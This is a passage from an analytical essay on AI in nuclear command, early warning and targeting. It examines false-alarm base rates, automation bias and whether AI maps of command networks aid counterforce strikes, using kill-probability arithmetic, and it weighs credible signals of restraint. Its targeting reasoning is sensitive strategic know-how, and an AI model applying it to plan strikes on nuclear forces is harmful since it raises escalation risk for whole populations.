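Wright points out that tensions with the Soviet Union were fairly low in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start. Officers in a conventional war between nuclear powers would have more reason to believe an alarm. If they think one ambiguous event in 100 is a nuclear attack, instead of one in 1,000, the same alarm from the same classifier means a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 9 percent.

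The classifier would probably get worse, too. Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that it may differ from the peacetime data used to train a system. Jamming, burning fuel depots and hundreds of conventional launches could all cause errors. If wartime conditions raised each sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, the chance that two independent alarms meant a real attack would fall from 91 to 28 percent, assuming attacks still made up one event in 1,000.

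Chambers and colleagues expect states to lose sensors in a conventional war. If an attacker destroys the radars, there may be nothing left to confirm the satellites' reports. Leaders who require two sources might then have to ignore a real attack, while those who accept one might act on an alarm that is probably false. An AI could still estimate the probability of an attack from the remaining data, so designers would have to make sure it also showed what was missing.

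Cruise missiles are harder than ballistic missiles to confirm with two kinds of sensor, because they give off much less heat and don't follow a predictable arc. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast would probably go undetected all the way to their targets.

The human checks might also weaken. Hayes explains that American forces overseas accept more false reports in return for faster warning, because short-range missiles can arrive quickly. In peacetime, operators there must take two actions to send a missile report, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis or war. Much of the same satellite system also helps warn of an attack on the United States, and Hayes worries that regional errors could now spread rapidly through a centralised network.

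Messmer cites a case from September 1983 in which human judgement helped. A new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm, partly because the United States seemed unlikely to attack with only five missiles and partly because the system was new. Both reasons would be weaker in a conventional war with a mature AI warning system, because a small nuclear strike would be more plausible and years of good performance might have taught officers to trust the machine.

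### Trusting the machine too much

Psychologists call undue deference to computers "automation bias." Lin imagines an automated system that takes in satellite and radar data and gives a national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would still make the decision, so a human would technically be in the loop. But if all the leader's information came from that system, the leader could not tell whether the recommendation was wrong.

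Automation bias could cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose officers receive 1,000 false alarms and correctly reject 95 percent of them, so 50 reach their superiors. An AI filter removes 800 of the false alarms before anyone sees them. If the officers then trust the remaining 200 more and reject only 70 percent, 60 reach their superiors, which is 10 more than without the filter.

Leaders might also misunderstand the software's output. In the earlier example, a briefer could accurately say that the classifier detects 99 percent of attacks. A frightened leader might take this to mean a 99 percent chance that an attack is under way, when the true figure is 9 percent. It would be safer to report the 9 percent, along with the assumption it depends on about how common attacks are.

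Jack Shanahan, an American general, writes in an article for the Arms Control Association that leaders may not know that AI has influenced the information they see. For example, an analyst might use an intelligence report summarised by a language model in a warning assessment. Shanahan wants American national security leaders to require disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. With that disclosure, a leader's advisers would know where to look for errors, though they would still have to correct them.

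In partial reply to these worries, Chambers and colleagues say that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. They think a massive American launch in response to a purely false alarm is extremely unlikely, because even a president who believed the warning would seldom have a good reason to order one. They are more worried that leaders in the middle of a conflict will misunderstand a real attack or the enemy's intentions. AI would have the fewest relevant examples to learn from in that situation, even though leaders would need help most.

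### Does better warning give leaders more time?

Messmer argues that AI in early-warning systems could reduce the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to reduce false alarms and speed up the confirmation of real threats. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

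Reducing false alarms seems more valuable than confirming real attacks sooner. If software shows after two minutes that a supposed missile is only sunlight, nobody has to wake the president. Confirming a real attack two minutes sooner helps only if the president gets that extra time to decide how to respond.

Earlier improvements in warning are only partly encouraging, because the United States used some of the extra time to make a rapid launch possible. The National Security Archive says that the radars of the early 1960s gave the country about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and that later satellites gave 25 to 30. In the late 1970s, American war plans added an option to launch while under attack, which depends on such warning. Blair believes this weakened the safeguards against acting on a false alarm.

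AI could have a similar effect. According to Mishra and Reiner, Strategic Command says it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making," but faster decisions aren't necessarily more careful. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that AI might shorten decision times so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

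Governments can also gain time without AI. Acton proposes an option called "decide under attack," in which the president could order a response that takes place later, and so would no longer have to choose within minutes between launching and losing the chance to respond. This option requires forces and communications that can survive the attack. Chambers and colleagues also recommend improving survivability, but want to keep the option of a rapid launch.

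In a conventional war, the attacked state would have more than 30 minutes to make many of the hardest judgements. If it loses a radar on Tuesday and two relays on Wednesday, its analysts may have hours or days to work out what happened. AI could keep a running account of what has failed, what probably caused each failure and which links still work. Staff could call the sites, send someone to look, and correct the software's mistakes before briefing the leader. This seems the most promising way for AI to lower *r*.

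If AI is used to speed up decisions, the safest design would probably give each type of sensor its own AI. Richter and Tom mention this possibility, with one algorithm assessing only the satellite data and another only the radar data. Leaders would see both assessments, and a combined picture could still help with tracking. Developers would also have to train the two systems separately and keep a direct link to the original sensor data for officers who doubted the result.

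The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular, independent reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. One useful test would be to recreate the 1979 false alarm. Reviewers could put a simulated attack into the central computer of an isolated copy of the warning system while its satellite and radar feeds showed nothing unusual, and check whether the AI flagged the mismatch. They could then put the same simulated attack into the satellite feed, the radar feed and both together, to find out how much of the system an intruder would have to control before the officers believed the attack was real.

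## Does the same map make a deliberate attack on nuclear forces easier?

A map of the nodes to spare can also be used as a target list. In the 1,000-node example, the map flagged 83 nodes, 45 of which actually served nuclear forces. A planner trying to avoid nuclear escalation would spare all 83, but one trying to disarm the enemy would bomb them and, if every weapon worked, destroy 90 percent of its nuclear command. Without the map, that second planner would need about 900 random strikes to do as much damage.

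Better software can't remove this problem, because every improvement in the map helps both the planner trying to avoid nuclear forces and the planner trying to attack them. Strategists use "counterforce" for an attack on an adversary's nuclear forces or their command, meant to disarm it or limit the damage it can do. Such an attack is deliberate escalation, so a map could make inadvertent escalation rarer and still make nuclear war more likely. Much depends on how close attackers already are to being able to disarm a nuclear state and how much a function map would add.

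### Accuracy and sensors

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in reinforced silos, for example), by hiding them, and by having more than an enemy can destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining these defences. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a short version of their article, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, because missile guidance had improved and submarines knew their own positions more precisely.

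When each warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker needed 25 warheads for a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo, and so 5,000 for a field of 200. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance, 200 warheads, one per silo, would destroy all but about 20. Assuming that warheads fail independently, two per silo would leave an average of two silos intact, and three per silo would give an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. According to the Belfer Center brief, conventional weapons can now also destroy some targets of this kind.

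Hidden weapons have been harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but the official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Many of the targets seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers to the sensors. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) contrasts this with Lieber and Press's model of how well modern sensors could watch North Korea's roads. In the model, 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the road network up to 50 times a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about 19 kilometres between them. Adding eight drones would allow nearly continuous coverage of about 97 percent of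 the network.

Loss points out that the model counts any launcher a sensor sees as recognised. In practice, software has to pick out a few missile trucks among many ordinary ones. Loss doubted in 2019 that AI could do this reliably enough for a disarming attack, but computer vision has improved so much since then that this judgement is a poor guide to what today's systems can recognise. Loss's objection about testing has held up better. Nobody can fully test such software without using it against a real adversary that is trying to fool it, and doing so could start a nuclear war.

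Lieber and Press think the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They argue these weapons could deter an adversary from starting a war or from using nuclear weapons in one, and could protect people if deterrence failed. A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to doubt that the United States would use a map of Chinese nuclear command only to avoid striking it.

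### Submarines and mobile missiles in the age of AI

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal for an attacker to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin warns that if AI and advanced sensors allowed a state to locate an adversary's missile submarines, that state might be more likely to attempt a disarming attack. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might help find them. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that look for a submarine's wake. It might also help a state hack into the systems its adversary uses to communicate with its submarines.

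Winter-Levy doubts that AI would make the oceans transparent enough to expose submarines. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time, since a single one can carry up to 200 warheads.

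However, one side has held a temporary advantage before. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The United States did not attack, but this is weak evidence of American restraint, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

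*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that the main obstacle to a disarming attack has been the cost of building enough satellites, underwater drones, missiles and interceptors, rather than physics. AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only one side had such AI, the other might not be able to afford countermeasures. Radar satellites that look for submarine wakes could also track missile trucks.

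Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cut would be difficult. At two rocket companies, research and administration made up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the companies to lower production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some of this to come from cheaper components, such as the devices satellites use to tell which way they are pointing. These can sell for over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand.

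The disagreement is partly about speed. Winter-Levy assumes that states will have time to respond to each new sensor, while Pimpale imagines a lead too large for the other side to close. Lalwani acknowledges that a very rapid acceleration in AI could change her assessment. But under either view, a function map would describe the network that sends a submarine its orders and wouldn't find the submarine at sea.

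### Schneider's table

The shape of that network affects what kind of nuclear danger it creates, according to Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. She compares networks with a few large hubs to networks with many small nodes. She also compares networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces to networks that keep the two separate.

| | A few large hubs with few routes between them | Many small nodes with many routes between them |
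|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

In her account, inadvertent escalation comes from uncertainty about which hubs serve nuclear forces, while deliberate attacks come from certainty. An attacker who knows which network is nuclear, and expects to disable it widely and for a long time, may be tempted to strike first.

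Schneider writes about cyberattacks, and nobody has tested the hypotheses in her table, which come from network theory, against wars. If she is right, though, a function map gives the attacker some of the certainty that would otherwise come from separate networks. The hubs in the upper left of the table are still entangled, but the attacker now knows which ones matter to nuclear forces and what would fail without them. This makes the attacker less likely to hit one by mistake but more tempted to hit them all on purpose. The same trade-off applies to the advice, from Logan and others, that China should separate its nuclear and conventional command.

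In the earlier example, a map that halved the risk at each node cut the chance of inadvertent nuclear use from about 1.8 to 1.3 percent. That gain would disappear if having the map made a deliberate disarming attack half a percentage point more likely. If such an attack would kill ten times as many people as the limited nuclear use the map prevented, an increase of 0.05 percentage points would cancel the gain.

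But the map creates less temptation to attack a network in the right-hand column. If orders can travel by dozens of routes, knowing every route doesn't make it much easier to stop the orders.

### How far the two uses overlap

Sparing nuclear command and destroying nuclear forces both require high recall, but they differ in most other ways.

| | To spare nuclear command | To disarm the adversary |
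|---|---|---|
| Function of fixed nodes | Essential | Essential for attacking command, less so for attacking the weapons |
| Current position of launchers and submarines | Useful when striking nearby | Essential |
| Weapons that arrive before the target moves or fires | Not needed | Essential |
| Cost of missing one | Perhaps one alarming strike | Perhaps nuclear retaliation |
| Cost of a false alarm | An ordinary target left standing | A wasted weapon |

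Suppose an adversary has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker can find and destroy each with 95 percent probability, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 percent. The attacker would need about 99.9 percent per launcher to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all.

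Even perfect weapons can't reliably destroy launchers that the software fails to find. If software finds 90 percent of 100 launchers and weapons destroy 99 percent of those it finds, about 11 survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is around 1 in 100,000. In the 1,000-node example, the same 90 percent recall prevented almost nine-tenths of the accidental damage to nuclear command. A map can therefore be good enough to prevent most of that damage while falling far short of what a disarming strike requires.

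One complication is that failures may not be independent. If the attacker's whole system has a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of failing completely, five of 100 launchers still survive on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 95 percent. An overconfident leader might find that tempting, despite the 5 percent chance of facing every launcher the adversary has.

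The other complication is missile defence. Suppose each launcher carries one warhead and the attacker's interceptors stop 80 percent of the missiles fired by surviving launchers. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the interceptors raise the chance that no warhead lands from 0.6 to 37 percent. Without interceptors, the attacker would need a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher to get the same result. Pimpale notes that the United States is already pursuing space-based interceptors through its Golden Dome programme.

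An attacker who only wants to limit damage doesn't need to destroy everything either. Loss warns that leaders who believed a nuclear attack was coming anyway might consider an imperfect strike good enough, since facing five launchers is better than facing 100. An imperfect map could then help with both uses.

Timing is still a large obstacle to attacking mobile launchers. Pimpale says a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would have moved almost seven kilometres by then. A map of fixed relays doesn't show where the launcher has gone. But mobile missiles need at least one open channel to receive orders, as Loss observes, so knowing which relay serves a brigade could narrow the search for it.

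### Why command nodes might need fewer hits

Using the map to avoid nuclear forces and using it to attack them overlap most when the attacker's target is the command network itself. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that even the United States, with its dispersed and redundant network, probably has only a few dozen critical command nodes, compared with hundreds of targets associated directly with missiles, bombers and submarines. If there are 30 such nodes and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is about 21 percent. For 100 launchers, it would be 0.6 percent. If the chance of destroying each node rises to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 30 rises to 74 percent.

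Press explains that the attacker may only need to delay warnings, decisions or orders long enough for other weapons to destroy the missiles. If warheads will reach a silo field in 15 minutes and the defender can normally get a launch order there in 12, damaged relays that delay the order by five minutes would make it arrive too late. The same delay would matter little to a submarine that can stay hidden for weeks.

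Limited damage to command can look alarming because the incidental damage of a conventional campaign might look just like the first hits in a campaign to delay a launch order.

Schneider considers the few command nodes at the top of a nuclear network almost ideal targets for a deliberate cyberattack, but also the hardest to get into. A function map might show an attacker which cable or relay to aim at, but the attacker would still need access to it.

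Imperfect recall protects command networks too, if they have enough spare routes. The map in the 1,000-node example missed five nuclear-serving nodes. If any one of those five could relay a launch order, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of being out of action, the order would still get through more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if all five were minor relays that depended on one hub the map had found, an attacker could cut them all off by destroying the hub.

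How much damage a state can tolerate also depends on its plans. Press says a command network built only for retaliation needs just enough capacity to send a simple order to attack targets chosen in advance. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia also rely on nuclear weapons to stop a superior conventional army. To use them that way, their leaders need to follow the battlefield, know which of their weapons survive, plan a limited strike, judge its effect and then negotiate. Even modest damage could make this impossible. A function map of one of these countries would therefore have to mark more nodes as nuclear-serving, giving an attacker a longer list of nodes to avoid, or to hit if it wanted to disable the nuclear forces.

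### Fear can come first

A map can be dangerous before it is good enough for a disarming strike, because military planners tend to prepare for the worst case. Loss points out that the United States keeps land-based missiles partly in case its submarines become vulnerable one day, and that China and Russia worry about American missile defences mainly because of what they might become. Loss expects a state such as North Korea to react to AI-assisted surveillance by giving lower commanders authority to launch, keeping warheads with their missiles and holding its forces on high alert. These steps make the arsenal harder to destroy but raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

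Schneider cites a 2022 North Korean law that threatens pre-emptive nuclear use if the country's leaders judge that a fatal attack on "important strategic objects" is on the horizon. They might make that judgement sooner if they learned that the United States had mapped those objects.

Pimpale expects major powers that fear an AI-assisted attack to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching when they detect an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a more extreme response. If governments came to believe that AI as capable as humans at every mental task would let its owner dominate everyone else, they would have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. This would be especially plausible if the rival couldn't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage. A function map gives its owner a much smaller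 advantage, but the owner has the same trouble credibly promising not to exploit it.

Chinese views on whether AI threatens nuclear forces are mixed. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify arms races. But Saalman also describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they can't guess each other's intentions. The report also suggested that countries could strengthen their missile silos to deal with new threats. Given the accuracy figures above, stronger silos alone seem unlikely to be enough.

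The attacker's leaders may be more cautious than the adversary fears. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Many presidents would probably have doubts. But Chinese leaders can't rely on a future American president being sceptical, and Schneider cites wargame research suggesting that having a cyber weapon aimed at the other side's nuclear forces can make leaders overconfident.

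### AI can help the defender too

AI can also help states protect their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy notes that Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they could use their own underwater sensors to protect the submarines from hunters. Geist argues that AI may also help with disguise. Schneider adds that AI can help a state keep track of events by combining data from many sensors, even after some of those sensors are lost.

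Hiding command nodes also makes it harder for an enemy to avoid hitting them, but helping a network recover doesn't have this drawback. If AI could quickly reroute a state's messages, as CNA suggested, the state's leaders would have less reason to care whether the enemy had a map of the network. The obstacle is cost, since the safest option in Schneider's table is also the most expensive.

A state that is far behind in AI may find it hard to keep up. Pimpale illustrates this with the cost of interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the state with the missiles can outbuild the defence cheaply. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defence. The same reasoning applies to sensors and decoys, although nobody has good figures for those.

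### Could a state promise to use the map only for restraint?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for ensuring that a function map is used only for restraint, but it is possible to work out what such a plan might involve.

The owner could withhold the map and have planners submit each proposed target to a system that answers "proceed" or "refer to a senior official" without explanation. The system would answer "refer" for hospitals, dams and embassies as well as nuclear command, so one answer would reveal little. Someone who submitted all 1,000 nodes could still reconstruct much of the list, so the system would have to limit queries and record who made them.

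The owner could also have a separate agency hold the map and keep it from the people who plan nuclear strikes. The agency could leave out information useful mainly for a disarming strike, such as the movements of mobile launchers. It would need strong security, because a central collection would be very valuable to a thief. If China stole the American map of China's network, it would learn which of its nuclear nodes the United States had missed. Lin suggests that AI could help control access to nuclear weapons by recognising authorised people and flagging signs that someone has become unreliable. Similar tools could protect the map from a spy, but they would not stop a president from ordering the agency to hand it over.

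Finally, the owner could publicly promise not to attack nuclear command. Current declarations on AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern human control, and a human could order a disarming attack without breaking them. Even these commitments are unsettled. Saalman notes that China endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024 but returned in 2025 to a broader phrase about "relevant weapon systems."

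The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop targeting software from adding a flagged node to a strike plan. This would help prevent hasty or mistaken strikes, but a government that had decided to disarm its adversary could switch the firebreak off.

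### Why the other side might not believe it

Even if these restrictions are sincere, they might not reassure an adversary, who can't see them. Lin argues that high-confidence verification of limits on military AI would be unlike anything in the history of nuclear arms control. Satellites can detect the construction of silos or submarines, but AI work happens indoors, and inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code it is actually running. A determined cheat could easily disguise that code's purpose. Lin adds that joining such an agreement would require a state to give up useful civilian and military tools, and concludes that nations should not rely on one.

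A function map is an especially difficult case. The finished list might fit on a memory stick, and nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy. The same software and file also serve both uses, since one planner can use them to avoid a relay and another to destroy it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) partly answers Lin by proposing to use computer hardware to provide guarantees about how states develop AI, including a guarantee that one state's work will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent. If this worked, it could make some limits on developing powerful AI verifiable. It would probably do less about a map that already exists, because reading a list of targets doesn't require an advanced AI chip.

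Lin's argument is therefore persuasive about limits on the map, but it doesn't rule out limits on the other things a disarming attack needs, many of which are large, physical and visible.

### Which signals would be costly enough?

Restraint is most believable, as noted earlier, when it would undermine a disarming attack. To put this more exactly, let *V* be the value of being believed. Let *C*ₛ be the cost of the signal to a state that only wants to spare nuclear command, and *C*ₐ the cost to a state that wants to disarm its adversary. The signal separates the two if

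*C*ₛ < *V* < *C*ₐ

A verbal promise fails this test. The adversary must also be able to see that the owner is paying the cost.

| Signal | Can the adversary check it? | Cost to a state that only wants to spare nuclear command | Cost to a state planning to disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack nuclear command | No | Very low | Very low |
| Keeping the map in a separate agency | No | Low | Low, because it can secretly make a copy |
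| Keeping missile submarines far from the adversary's coast | Hardly, because submarines hide | Low to moderate | High |
| Limiting the number of radar satellites | Yes | High, because conventional forces need them | High |
| Limiting interceptors in space | Yes | Moderate | High |

This is difficult because modern conventional forces depend on the same surveillance, such as radar satellites, and the same precise weapons that a counterforce attack would need, according to the Belfer Center brief. The brief expects the United States to keep improving these tools whatever it decides about nuclear strategy. Loss similarly argues that they can't be kept separate from counterforce, especially as an adversary sees them. A limit strict enough to reassure China might also prevent the United States from fighting the conventional war in which it wanted to show restraint.

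A limit on interceptors in space looks more promising. These interceptors contribute less to a conventional war, and in the earlier calculation they greatly improved the odds of a disarming attack. The tens of thousands in Pimpale's scenario would also be hard to hide. But the United States would lose some protection against missile attack, and a limit would conflict with its current plans. Pimpale also doubts that the country leading in AI would sign a treaty that mainly benefited the country behind. The leading country might have more reason to sign if it feared inadvertent escalation enough to value the other side's confidence.

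Another believable signal would be to accept a larger or better-protected arsenal on the other side. If the adversary in the earlier example doubled its launchers from 100 to 200, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each would have about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, down from 37 percent. A state that only wanted to avoid accidents would lose little by allowing this, provided the larger arsenal didn't make the adversary more aggressive, while a state planning a disarming attack would lose much more. The increase would also protect the adversary if the promise turned out to be false.

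North Korea is the hardest case because American policy openly calls for finding, tracking and targeting the mobile missiles of regional adversaries. A promise to use a map of North Korea only for restraint would contradict that policy. Loss adds that efforts to keep up with a growing North Korean arsenal could eventually threaten China's nuclear forces too, even if the United States didn't intend this.
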